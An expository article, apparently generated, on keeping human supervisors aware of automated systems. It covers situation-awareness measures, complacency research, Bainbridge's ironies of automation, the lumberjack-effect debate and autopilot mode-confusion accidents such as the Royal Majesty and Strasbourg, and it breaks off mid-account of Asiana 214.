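# Keeping Human Supervisors Aware of an Automated System's State, from Autopilot Handover to Robot Swarms

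## What a supervisor needs to know about an automated system

In supervisory control, a machine does the moment-to-moment work while a person, called the supervisor or operator, sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight. So do power-station operators, drivers of cars that steer themselves and people who command groups of robots. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have tried to define what a supervisor has to know to step in well, and to measure whether a given supervisor knows it.

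On June 9, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard, on a voyage that ended in an accident. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a satellite (GPS) receiver to correct for wind and current. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) reports that the receiver's antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect that change, so it steered by the estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest. The receiver sounded a one-second alarm and showed two tiny abbreviations on its own screen, in the chart room behind the bridge console, but the console itself looked the same as before.

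The ship sailed on like this for about 33 hours. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) gives the officers' account of the last evening. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and took it for that buoy. Glare kept him from checking by eye. The target was probably another buoy, marking a shoal about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red ones, which the second officer acknowledged but did not act on. At about 22:25 the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. No one was injured, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

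To prevent this, the officer on watch had to know that the receiver had lost its satellites, that the autopilot was therefore no longer correcting for drift, and that the ship would keep drifting toward shallow water. With that knowledge, ordinary seamanship would have been enough. The NTSB called the fault a "silent" failure, a term for any automation error that occurs without warning the human.

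### Levels of automation

How much a supervisor must know, and how soon, depends on the division of labor. For cars the usual scale runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Two of the steps between matter most for supervision. In partial automation (Level 2) the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road throughout. In conditional automation (Level 3) the car drives itself within set limits, and the driver may look away but must respond when the car asks. A Level 2 driver has to notice trouble unprompted. A Level 3 driver gets a prompt, but may have to work out the whole traffic scene from nothing in a few seconds. (At Level 4 the car must reach a safe stop without human help, at least within its limits, so the problem largely goes away.)

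Robot groups have no such settled scale, but the case for a supervisor is similar. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reviews work on swarms, which are groups of many robots whose collective behavior arises from local rules. In one set of simulated foraging missions, even a simple autonomous swarm did better than people who controlled the robots' low-level actions, but people were better at adapting to unstructured surroundings. This suggests that the human should monitor and redirect the swarm rather than control the robots' low-level actions.

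A person in such a job may stop following the system closely enough to step in effectively, which human-factors researchers call being out of the loop. Hussein and Abbass describe people in that state as observers more than supervisors, and much less able to correct a failure. Having too little work is one possible cause.

### Three levels of awareness

An out-of-the-loop supervisor lacks what is usually called situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, the most widely used, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future.

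A driver in a Level 2 car comes to roadworks where the lane markings have gone. Perception (Level 1 of awareness, unrelated to the car levels) is seeing that the lane symbol on the dashboard has turned gray. Comprehension (Level 2) is understanding that the car has stopped steering. Projection (Level 3) is anticipating that the car will run wide at the bend ahead. For a supervisor with twelve search drones on a map, perception is seeing that three of them have stopped moving. Comprehension is realizing that they have lost their radio link behind a ridge rather than finished their sector. Projection is working out that the valley beyond will still be unsearched when the other nine run low on battery. In both cases, a person can perceive the change without understanding it, and may still appear to be monitoring the display well.

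In these examples, supervisors need to be aware of both the machine's own state (a gray symbol, a lost link) and its surroundings (a bend, a ridge). Hussein and Abbass separate the two for swarms and add a third, the progress of the mission. On the Royal Majesty, the officers had considerable evidence about the surroundings, including unexpected lights and the absence of an expected buoy, but the console gave them no information about the machine's state. The mismatch between the surroundings and the console was the clue that something was wrong, but the second officer trusted the console.

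Charles Billings of Ohio State University, in a commentary for Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), offered a way to judge whether such a failure lies with the person or the design. He used Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness, which matches reality perfectly; attainable awareness, the best a perfect observer could do with the information available; and actual awareness, what a fallible person has. If actual awareness regularly falls short of the attainable, the remedy is training or clearer presentation. If the attainable falls short of the ideal, the information is missing or unusable, and the designer has to supply it. By this test the Royal Majesty's officers could have known better, since the correct information was available in the chart room and on a second, land-based radio-navigation receiver. But the design made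 that information hard to get, and the NTSB faulted both the officers and the design.

### Asking people what they know

Awareness can't be observed directly, so every measure of it is indirect. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 systematic reviews of at least 477 studies and counts 38 tools, most of them supported by little evidence. Four approaches matter most for supervisors of automation.

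Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the best-studied measure of situation awareness. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions at all three levels of awareness, such as which drone has the least battery, why one has stopped and which will reach the boundary first. The experimenter then checks the answers against the true state of the simulation. Experimenters cannot freeze traffic on a real motorway, and Hussein and Abbass add that the correct answers in a real mission are not known in advance. Critics also object that blanking the screens tests memory, whereas a working operator who forgets a number can look at it again. To decide what to ask, someone must first analyze the task in depth.

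In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions one at a time without freezing the task or hiding the displays, and records how accurate each answer is and how long it took. The idea is that someone who knows where to find a fact has useful awareness even without remembering it. But answering is extra work. People can also put off a question until they are ready, so SPAM tends to sample quiet moments and miss busy ones, when awareness is most likely to fail.

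Self-ratings are easy to collect, since people simply score their own awareness after a trial on a scale such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). However, people do not know what they have missed. The Royal Majesty's second officer might well have rated his awareness as good if asked at 22:00 that night. Ratings also depend on how the task went, because people who did well tend to conclude that they understood it.

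Eye tracking runs continuously and doesn't require asking the person questions, which makes it attractive for cars. It shows where a person looked but not whether they understood what they saw, so it mainly measures perception, the first level of situation awareness. In one review reported by Moens and colleagues, only four of the ten studies that compared gaze with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation with any gaze measure. Workload, emotion and changing light also affect the readings.

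### Which measure works best

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, pooled 243 studies to compare SAGAT with SPAM. Sensitivity was the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as a difference between two displays. It was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for other real-time questions. SPAM interfered with people's work in 40% of the studies that tested for interference. The two methods predicted performance equally well.

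The 94% figure covers only the 64 studies that, as Moens and colleagues explain, used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and separate analysis of levels or questions. Across all 152 studies the figure was 85.5%, still well ahead of SPAM. Endsley's analysis also counters some of the complaints about SAGAT. It found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory, and none of the 11 studies that looked for harm from the freezes found any. Endsley invented SAGAT, so an independent analysis would have been preferable. But Moens and colleagues, after weighing the reviews together, also recommend SAGAT as current best practice, while noting that evidence for its reliability is thin and mixed.

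Endsley had compared objective and subjective measures a year earlier, in a meta-analysis that Moens and colleagues summarize. Some studies found moderate correlations between SART and the question-based methods, but most found no significant correlation. SART scores did correlate with workload and confidence, so self-ratings seem to reflect how confident and how heavily loaded people felt. Confidence is an especially poor measure of awareness for someone supervising automation that fails silently.

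### Does awareness predict performance?

Designers want to raise supervisors' awareness because they expect it to improve performance. Researchers disagree about how strong that link is, partly because they disagree about how to calculate it.

Endsley's 2021 analysis reported average correlations with performance of about 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that these averages included only results that had reached or nearly reached statistical significance. (Their critique has the earlier date because Endsley's article appeared online before its journal issue.) They re-examined 38 of the 46 papers and found 241 correlations, 124 of which the filter had excluded. When they included all the correlations, the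 average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

Endsley had also given a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant. That rule is very generous. If each of k independent tests has a probability δ of reaching significance, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − δ)^k. Bakdash and colleagues estimated δ at about 0.41 for a true correlation of 0.29 and a typical sample of 24 people. A paper with three correlations, the median number, would get full marks about four times in five.

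A broader meta-analysis by Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) covered 678 effects from 77 papers and found a correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. Squared, that means about 7% of the variation in performance goes along with awareness. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings the better-informed people did slightly worse. The most recent synthesis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), in the journal *Ergonomics*, drew on 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association with task performance. Only some of those effects concern performance, because the analysis also covered seven factors that might shape awareness. Of these, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness.

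The filtered figure of 0.46 is hard to defend, and something under 0.3 looks like a better estimate. Awareness can still be important even if the estimate is that low. Performance also depends on skill, time and the available controls, and a supervisor can perform well knowing almost nothing while the automation works, as the Royal Majesty's officers did for a day. An average over mostly routine work could easily understate how much awareness matters in the few minutes when the machine is wrong. However, raising SAGAT scores is not enough to show that a display prevents accidents.

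### Is it only a label?

Some critics reject the concept of situation awareness itself. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that it can lead to circular reasoning, in which an officer failed to act because he had lost situation awareness, and we know he had lost it because he failed to act. Billings repeated the warning and advised against using the concept to explain human error at all, though he agreed with Flach that it helps to define a problem for study. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, as quoted by Moens and colleagues, called it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel have argued that such concepts cannot be disproved. Dekker and others also think the three levels are too tidy for a process in which expectation and perception influence each other. The chief officer, for example, found the buoy because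 he expected it at that time and bearing.

Endsley replied to critics in several 2015 papers. She argued that the levels are not a fixed sequence and that expectations can direct what a person looks for. She also distinguished awareness from performance, since awareness makes a good outcome more likely but does not guarantee one. The answer to the charge of circularity is that SAGAT scores what people know when the simulation is frozen, before anyone has seen how they perform, so the score need not match the outcome.

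That answer holds for experiments. The low correlations even support it, because a mere label for good performance would track performance almost perfectly. The answer is weaker if the analyst keeps only the correlations that came out as hoped, which is why Bakdash and colleagues regard this filtering as an obstacle to falsification. It doesn't apply to accident reports, because nobody paused the events to ask the operators what they knew. Saying that the officers lost situation awareness would have added little to the Royal Majesty inquiry. The NTSB identified probable causes that someone could fix: overreliance on the automation, poor training, a badly designed bridge system and an officer who did not act on what the lookouts told him.

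## Why people lose track of automation they only watch

The Royal Majesty's second officer had a working radar and lookouts who spoke up, but he still trusted the console. People lose track of a machine for several reasons, which researchers have tried to separate in the laboratory. Their attention may fade or go elsewhere, or they may look straight at the display and still not follow what the machine is doing.

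### Waiting for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets late in a watch. He built a blank clock face with a single hand that stepped forward once a second and, about a dozen times each half-hour, jumped two steps at once. Observers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the figure rose only slightly after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

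In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

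Mackworth measured a smaller decline than Bainbridge's wording suggests. His observers still caught over 70% of the jumps at the end of two hours, but his signals came every few minutes, while a good autopilot may run for months without a serious fault. The vigilance decrement explains why a supervisor might miss a brief signal late in a shift, but not why successive officers failed to compare two position readings over 33 hours.

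### Complacency

Complacency, or checking automation less often than its actual reliability justifies, is a better candidate. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic test. The report *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design of the main experiment in detail.

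Twenty-four adults did three jobs in a simulated cockpit. They kept a drifting target centered with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two levels steady, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. When a pointer strayed, the automation was supposed to show a red warning and correct the fault within four seconds. If it missed the fault, the failure was silent, like the one on the Royal Majesty. A green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

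Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant-reliability condition, the automation caught 14 (87.5%) in every block for half the participants and 9 (56.25%) for the rest. In the variable condition, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

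The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In all eleven later blocks, the variable group caught significantly more of the faults that the automation missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but still detected fewer faults than the variable group.

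Neither fatigue nor ability can explain the gap, because both groups watched the same gauges for the same time and had done equally well when monitoring them by hand. The variable group also didn't neglect its other tasks, since its joystick and fuel scores were no worse. So the constant group apparently had the capacity to watch the gauges better but didn't use it.

Oddly, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose automation missed 7 faults in 16 were about as poor at catching them as people whose automation missed 2. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people form a fixed idea of a device when they first encounter it and keep that idea as long as the device behaves the same way. By this explanation, variable reliability prevents people from forming a fixed idea.

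The experiment's design may also explain the result. An undetected fault corrected itself after ten seconds, and a participant who had looked away got no sign that anything had gone wrong. Someone who missed most of the failures would therefore have had little reason to think the automation unreliable. The comparison between high and low reliability is also weak because the 24 participants were spread over four schedules, which left small groups. The experimenters counted detections rather than glances, so they inferred poor checking from low detection rates. Even so, neglecting a machine that misses 44% of faults is hard to justify under any checking schedule.

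### Somewhere else to look

In their 1993 article, Parasuraman and colleagues brought the total to 40 people and added a condition in which supervising the gauges was the only task. Complacency disappeared in that condition, and people detected failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Constant reliability impaired detection only when people had other tasks to do at the same time.

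The other work is usually worth doing, which is why people take it up. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults did the same three jobs, and the computer took over one of them for ten minutes at a time. When it took over the joystick or the fuel, people became more accurate and faster on the gauges, though the benefit shrank with practice. They paid less attention to the automated job. The experimenters had slipped small irregularities into it, such as a slow drift of the target or a pump that shut off late, and asked about them afterward. People reported 50% of the irregularities in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task. (They had to remember them until the end of the block, so these figures probably understate what they saw.)

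In that experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues also found no lasting drop in performance when people took the job back after ten minutes. A short break from control may do little harm, at least if the person knows when it will end.

Over time, these causes reinforce one another. When automation is reliable, people reasonably turn their attention to other tasks. They then miss silent failures, so those failures don't reduce their confidence in the automation. Endsley calls this general pattern the automation conundrum: the more capable and dependable the automation, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know when it fails.

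Inattention can cancel the benefit of more reliable automation. Suppose the automation catches a share r of all faults and the supervisor catches a share d of the rest, so that together they catch r + (1 − r)d. The complacency experiment used reliability levels of 56.25% and 87.5%. For illustration, let d be 0.8 for an attentive supervisor and 0.3 for an inattentive one. The attentive supervisor and the 56.25% machine together catch 91.25% of faults, the same share as the inattentive supervisor and the 87.5% machine.

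However, a machine that catches 99% of faults outperforms both of those teams even with nobody watching. Better automation can therefore reduce the number of missed faults even as it makes its supervisors worse. The remaining faults are still a concern because each one reaches a person who is less prepared for it, and a single one may be catastrophic.

### Watching instead of deciding

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris looked for a loss of awareness that wasn't caused by looking away. They gave people a car-navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much of the decision was left to the person. Then the expert system failed, and people had to navigate on their own.

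People who had handed over more of the decision were slower to decide after the failure and had lower situation awareness. Their comprehension suffered. They were worse at explaining what the facts on the screen meant for the route, though they could still report those facts. If they had simply stopped looking, their perception should have suffered too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing: people who check someone else's choice do not work through the situation as they would to make the choice themselves.

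Bainbridge had described a mechanism for this twelve years earlier. An operator running a plant by hand remembers the results of earlier predictions and decisions, such as which tank will fill next and what to do about it, rather than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, so manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't get that time and must act on very little information.

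In a later experiment, reported in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), 30 students cleared colored boxes from a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at its center. The ten levels of automation differed in how they divided four functions between student and computer: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. In two of the four ten-minute trials, control reverted to the student three times without warning, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters measured awareness with SAGAT.

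In normal operation, students handled the most boxes when the computer helped only with carrying out their plans. Help with devising a strategy reduced the number. Endsley and David Kaber's fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), also reports that people recovered less well from automation failures when they had been removed from carrying out the task. So the type of help that worked best in normal operation also left people least ready to take over. But awareness tended to rise with the degree of automation in this task, the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris had found. Passive processing is a risk, but automating a decision may also free a person to understand the rest of the situation.

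### Feedback that automation removes

When a tire loses air, a person steering by hand feels the wheel pull, while a person watching a machine steer sees a car going straight. Around 1980, Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens tested this kind of difference by changing, without warning, how a simulated vehicle responded to its controls. People who were steering noticed sooner than people watching an autopilot steer, and the researchers credited part of the advantage to the feel of the control stick.

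Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller holding a variable steady will "camouflage" a developing failure, so that no trend appears until the controller can no longer compensate. Kaber and Endsley describe a case in which an airliner's autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the crew did not notice the problem until the plane fell thousands of feet. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and should also monitor what they control for unusual movement.

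Unlike with the other causes, more effort by the supervisor may not help here. The information needed for ideal awareness isn't available, so it falls outside attainable awareness. Even an attentive supervisor can't tell from a steady altitude reading that the autopilot is using nearly all its control authority to hold that altitude.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge combined several of these problems into a criticism of how designers decide what to automate. Designers who consider the operator unreliable try to remove the operator by automating every task that seems possible to automate. The operator is left with what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when something goes wrong. People do these jobs badly, and the automation removes the practice that would help them improve.

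Taking over requires manual skill, which fades with disuse. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long time only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. The operator also has to take over when the process is already behaving abnormally and needs better control than usual. If the process then responds strangely, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction.

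Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge, and people retrieve knowledge best when they use it often. Bainbridge observed that most of the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators, who still had skills that their successors would never have learned.

If a computer was installed because it makes certain decisions faster and more accurately than a person, no person monitoring it can check in real time whether those decisions are correct. The supervisor can at most judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgment should be good enough to approve a decision it was not good enough to make. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

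Most of this is argument, supported by examples from process plants. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch to manual. The claim that monitoring is impossible seems too strong as a general rule, because checking a result can be far easier than producing it. On the Royal Majesty, a look at the second receiver would have exposed the error. Staying involved also has drawbacks. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

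### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

If automation reduces awareness, the loss should grow with the degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does. Wickens and his colleagues call this prediction the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails.

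In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors tested the prediction by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or covered later stages. The four stages are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At these stages, a medical system might respectively flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump.

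Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, scoring a tie where outcomes did not differ to a statistically significant degree. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every step up in automation raises the outcome and −1 if every step lowers it.

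| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but only the gain in routine performance has strong statistical support. The team used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in that direction. The results for failure and awareness met the usual 5% threshold, with p-values of about 0.03 and just under 0.05, while the drop in workload narrowly missed it at 0.056. None of the three would have met it on an ordinary two-tailed test. The awareness measure also combined answers to direct questions with errors such as following wrong advice.

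The costs appeared largest where automation not only interpreted the situation but also chose the action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and both came from the Berlin group to which two of the meta-analysis's authors belonged. The result fits the idea that making choices keeps people aware, but more experiments are needed before designers can treat the line as an established rule.

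### A challenge from the nuclear control room

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether such data could guide the design of complex workplaces. They then tested the prediction on licensed operating crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). The crews ran tests of the plant's pressure relief system manually and with three degrees of support from a computerized system that guided them.

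Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Neither workload nor performance when something failed changed as predicted. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model. Their main objection, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), is that in the simulator a valve would fail to close while the computerized procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that suggests a wrong step or suddenly shuts down. An aid that keeps working ought to help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and a more capable aid might help more.

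Wickens and colleagues also objected to the awareness measure, which asked operators how important different plant readings were in a given situation. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They noted that the study had no measure of routine performance, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference after a failure. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted those ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

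The objection about what failed is convincing and probably explains much of the disagreement. The nuclear study shows that a working aid can help expert crews handle a fault in the plant, but it offers little evidence about crews whose aid has misled them. The appeal to the crews' ratings is weaker, because self-ratings are a poor guide to awareness and the crews may have reported the effect they expected automation to have on them.

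Jamieson and Skraaning still have a strong point about the opposing evidence. Of the nine experiments in the meta-analysis that measured performance after a failure, the one with working air traffic controllers found no relation to the degree of automation. Expertise could plausibly protect people, because a licensed operator knows the plant well enough to work out its state again from a few readings, and works in a crew whose members can check one another. A student who first saw the task an hour ago has neither advantage. But experts could also be more at risk, if years of working with reliable equipment have taught them to trust it more than a student would after an hour.

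To separate these possibilities, experimenters would have to give professional crews an aid that works well for a long time and then goes wrong without warning. They would also have to measure routine performance, ask crews about the plant's current state rather than the importance of its readings, and recruit enough crews for a null result to be informative.

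## How pilots lose track of an autopilot's mode

An autopilot can follow the pilots' instructions exactly and still fly an airliner into a hillside if those instructions don't mean what the pilots think. No fault warning sounds, because no equipment has failed. The crew lacks mode awareness, which is knowing which operating mode an automated system is in and what it will do in that mode.

### What a mode is

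A mode determines what the automation controls and how. In heading mode an autopilot holds a compass direction, and in altitude hold it keeps the aircraft level. Several modes run at once, usually one for direction, one for climb or descent and one for engine thrust. The safety magazine AeroSafety World (2008) cites a Boeing estimate that a typical airliner has about 25 modes. Pilots tell which modes are active mainly by reading abbreviations at the top of the main flight display.

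One control can do different things in different modes. On the Airbus A320, pilots use the same knob to set either a vertical speed in feet per minute or a flight path angle in degrees, depending on which mode is active.

Modes can also change without a pilot's command. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) gives several examples. An autopilot that reaches its target altitude switches from climbing to holding that altitude. On the Boeing 737-300, if a pilot selects too high a rate of climb, the autopilot abandons that rate and changes to a mode that keeps the airspeed safe.

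Sometimes a pilot changes the mode without meaning to. In 1990 an A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. By Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot had selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one already set. Normally that would only have changed the target, but so close to the set altitude it activated open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the autopilot maintains speed by lowering the nose. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

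### Testing what pilots know about modes

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking for incidents in which the flight management system, the computer that plans and flies the route, had surprised them. The 135 pilots who replied supplied 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Another 38 reports concerned the logic of automatic climbs and descents, which pilots often could not anticipate. Pilots with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of what kinds of problems occur than of how common they are.

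The researchers then designed a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco based on the problems they had found. Twenty airline pilots flew it. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft type, and six were near the end of their training for it. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions in quiet moments.

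Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how they would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, pushes the levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it was for. Some pilots could explain the autothrottle's behavior in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

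Only five of the 20 pilots predicted both of the main mode indications for the takeoff run. Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing beams, and seven more suggested at least one method that would not have worked. When the experimenters cut off the signal for the descent path, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though its indicator had vanished from the display they were looking at. Yet fewer than six had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern.

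The pilots described the aborted takeoff rather than performing it, and two said they would have held the levers back by hand. Many of the questions also tested general knowledge of the system more than awareness of its current state. But a pilot who doesn't know that a mode can change has no reason to check for a change, so gaps in knowledge probably cause lapses in awareness.

### Strasbourg, 1992

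On January 20, 1992, an Air Inter A320 with 96 people aboard was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. To avoid a delay, the captain had switched from his planned approach to one that Air Inter crews rarely flew. The controller's radar guidance then left the aircraft to one side of the approach path. When it was time to descend, the pilots were still correcting their course and preparing the aircraft for landing.

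The procedure called for a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The rate this requires is the speed over the ground multiplied by the tangent of the angle. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, so at a typical approach speed of 145 knots:

145 × 101.3 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet per minute

The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the correct descent rate as about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft was moving faster than 145 knots, at roughly 170 knots over the ground, but even at that speed a 3.3-degree descent requires only about 990 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, on a path of about 11 degrees.

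| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:19:39 | The descent begins, at the correct distance from the airport |
| 18:19:53 | The descent rate passes 1,000 feet per minute |
| About 18:20:00 | The rate steadies at 3,300 feet per minute |
| 18:20:09 | The captain extends the airbrakes because the airspeed is rising |
| About 18:20:37 | The aircraft hits a mountain |

Eighty-seven people died. The suspected error involved the knob that set both descent angle and vertical speed. A pilot who turned it to 3.3, believing the autopilot was in angle mode when it was in vertical speed mode, would have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The window above the knob would have shown "-33" instead of "-3.3".

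The flight recorders did not store the active mode, so the investigators had to infer it. They found that even the steepest angle a pilot could select, 9.9 degrees, would have produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute at most. They also examined the descent rate at which the autopilot began to ease the aircraft into its steady descent. In vertical speed mode, with a target of 3,300 feet per minute, it would have done so 1,050 short of the target, at 2,250. In angle mode, it would have done so at about 1,965. The recording matched 2,250, and the Commission concluded that the aircraft was almost certainly in vertical speed mode.

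The Commission could not establish the reason for the high rate of descent "with any degree of certainty". It considered it "quite probable" that the captain either misunderstood the mode or set the wrong value. He might have forgotten to change modes, or pressed an identical button next to the knob. Or he might have known he was in vertical speed mode but dialed in 3.3 out of habit, having just said that number in his briefing. The Commission called an equipment fault "very improbable" but did not rule it out.

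Later summaries differ on how likely mode confusion was. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111* says that the inquiry found it "highly probable", which is stronger than the inquiry's own wording. Endsley's 2000 presentation, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, lists it only as a "possible mode awareness error", which is closer to the inquiry's wording.

Whatever the cause, neither pilot noticed the steep descent for almost a minute. Both were concentrating on the aircraft's direction, and they had left out many of the required call-outs and the checks of height against distance. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the copilot for 61. The displays also made the error hard to catch. The letters showing the mode on the control panel were about a third the size of the numbers, and the main flight display did not show the selected rate or angle at all. The flight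 director, a pair of bars that shows whether the aircraft is following its commands, would have been centered as usual, because the autopilot was carrying out its instruction accurately.

A small experiment suggests that other crews could easily have missed the same error, which makes it harder to blame the Strasbourg accident on one unusually careless crew. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, had 12 airline pilots fly simulated approaches in flight path angle mode. During one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the autopilot to vertical speed mode. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path. However, these pilots had not made the error themselves, and the result can't show what happened at Strasbourg.

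### San Francisco, 2013

On Asiana Airlines flight 214, the autothrottle did less than the crew intended, unlike the autopilot at Strasbourg, which did more. The Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on July 6, 2013, in clear weather, and three of the 307 people aboard died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him.

According to the NTSB's 2014 accident report, the aircraft was too high on its approach. At about 1,500 feet, roughly 80 seconds before impact, the pilot selected flight level change, a mode in which the autopilot heads for the altitude set on the control panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called hold. In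 hold, the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. He believed it would still add power if the speed fell too low, as it would have in most other modes.

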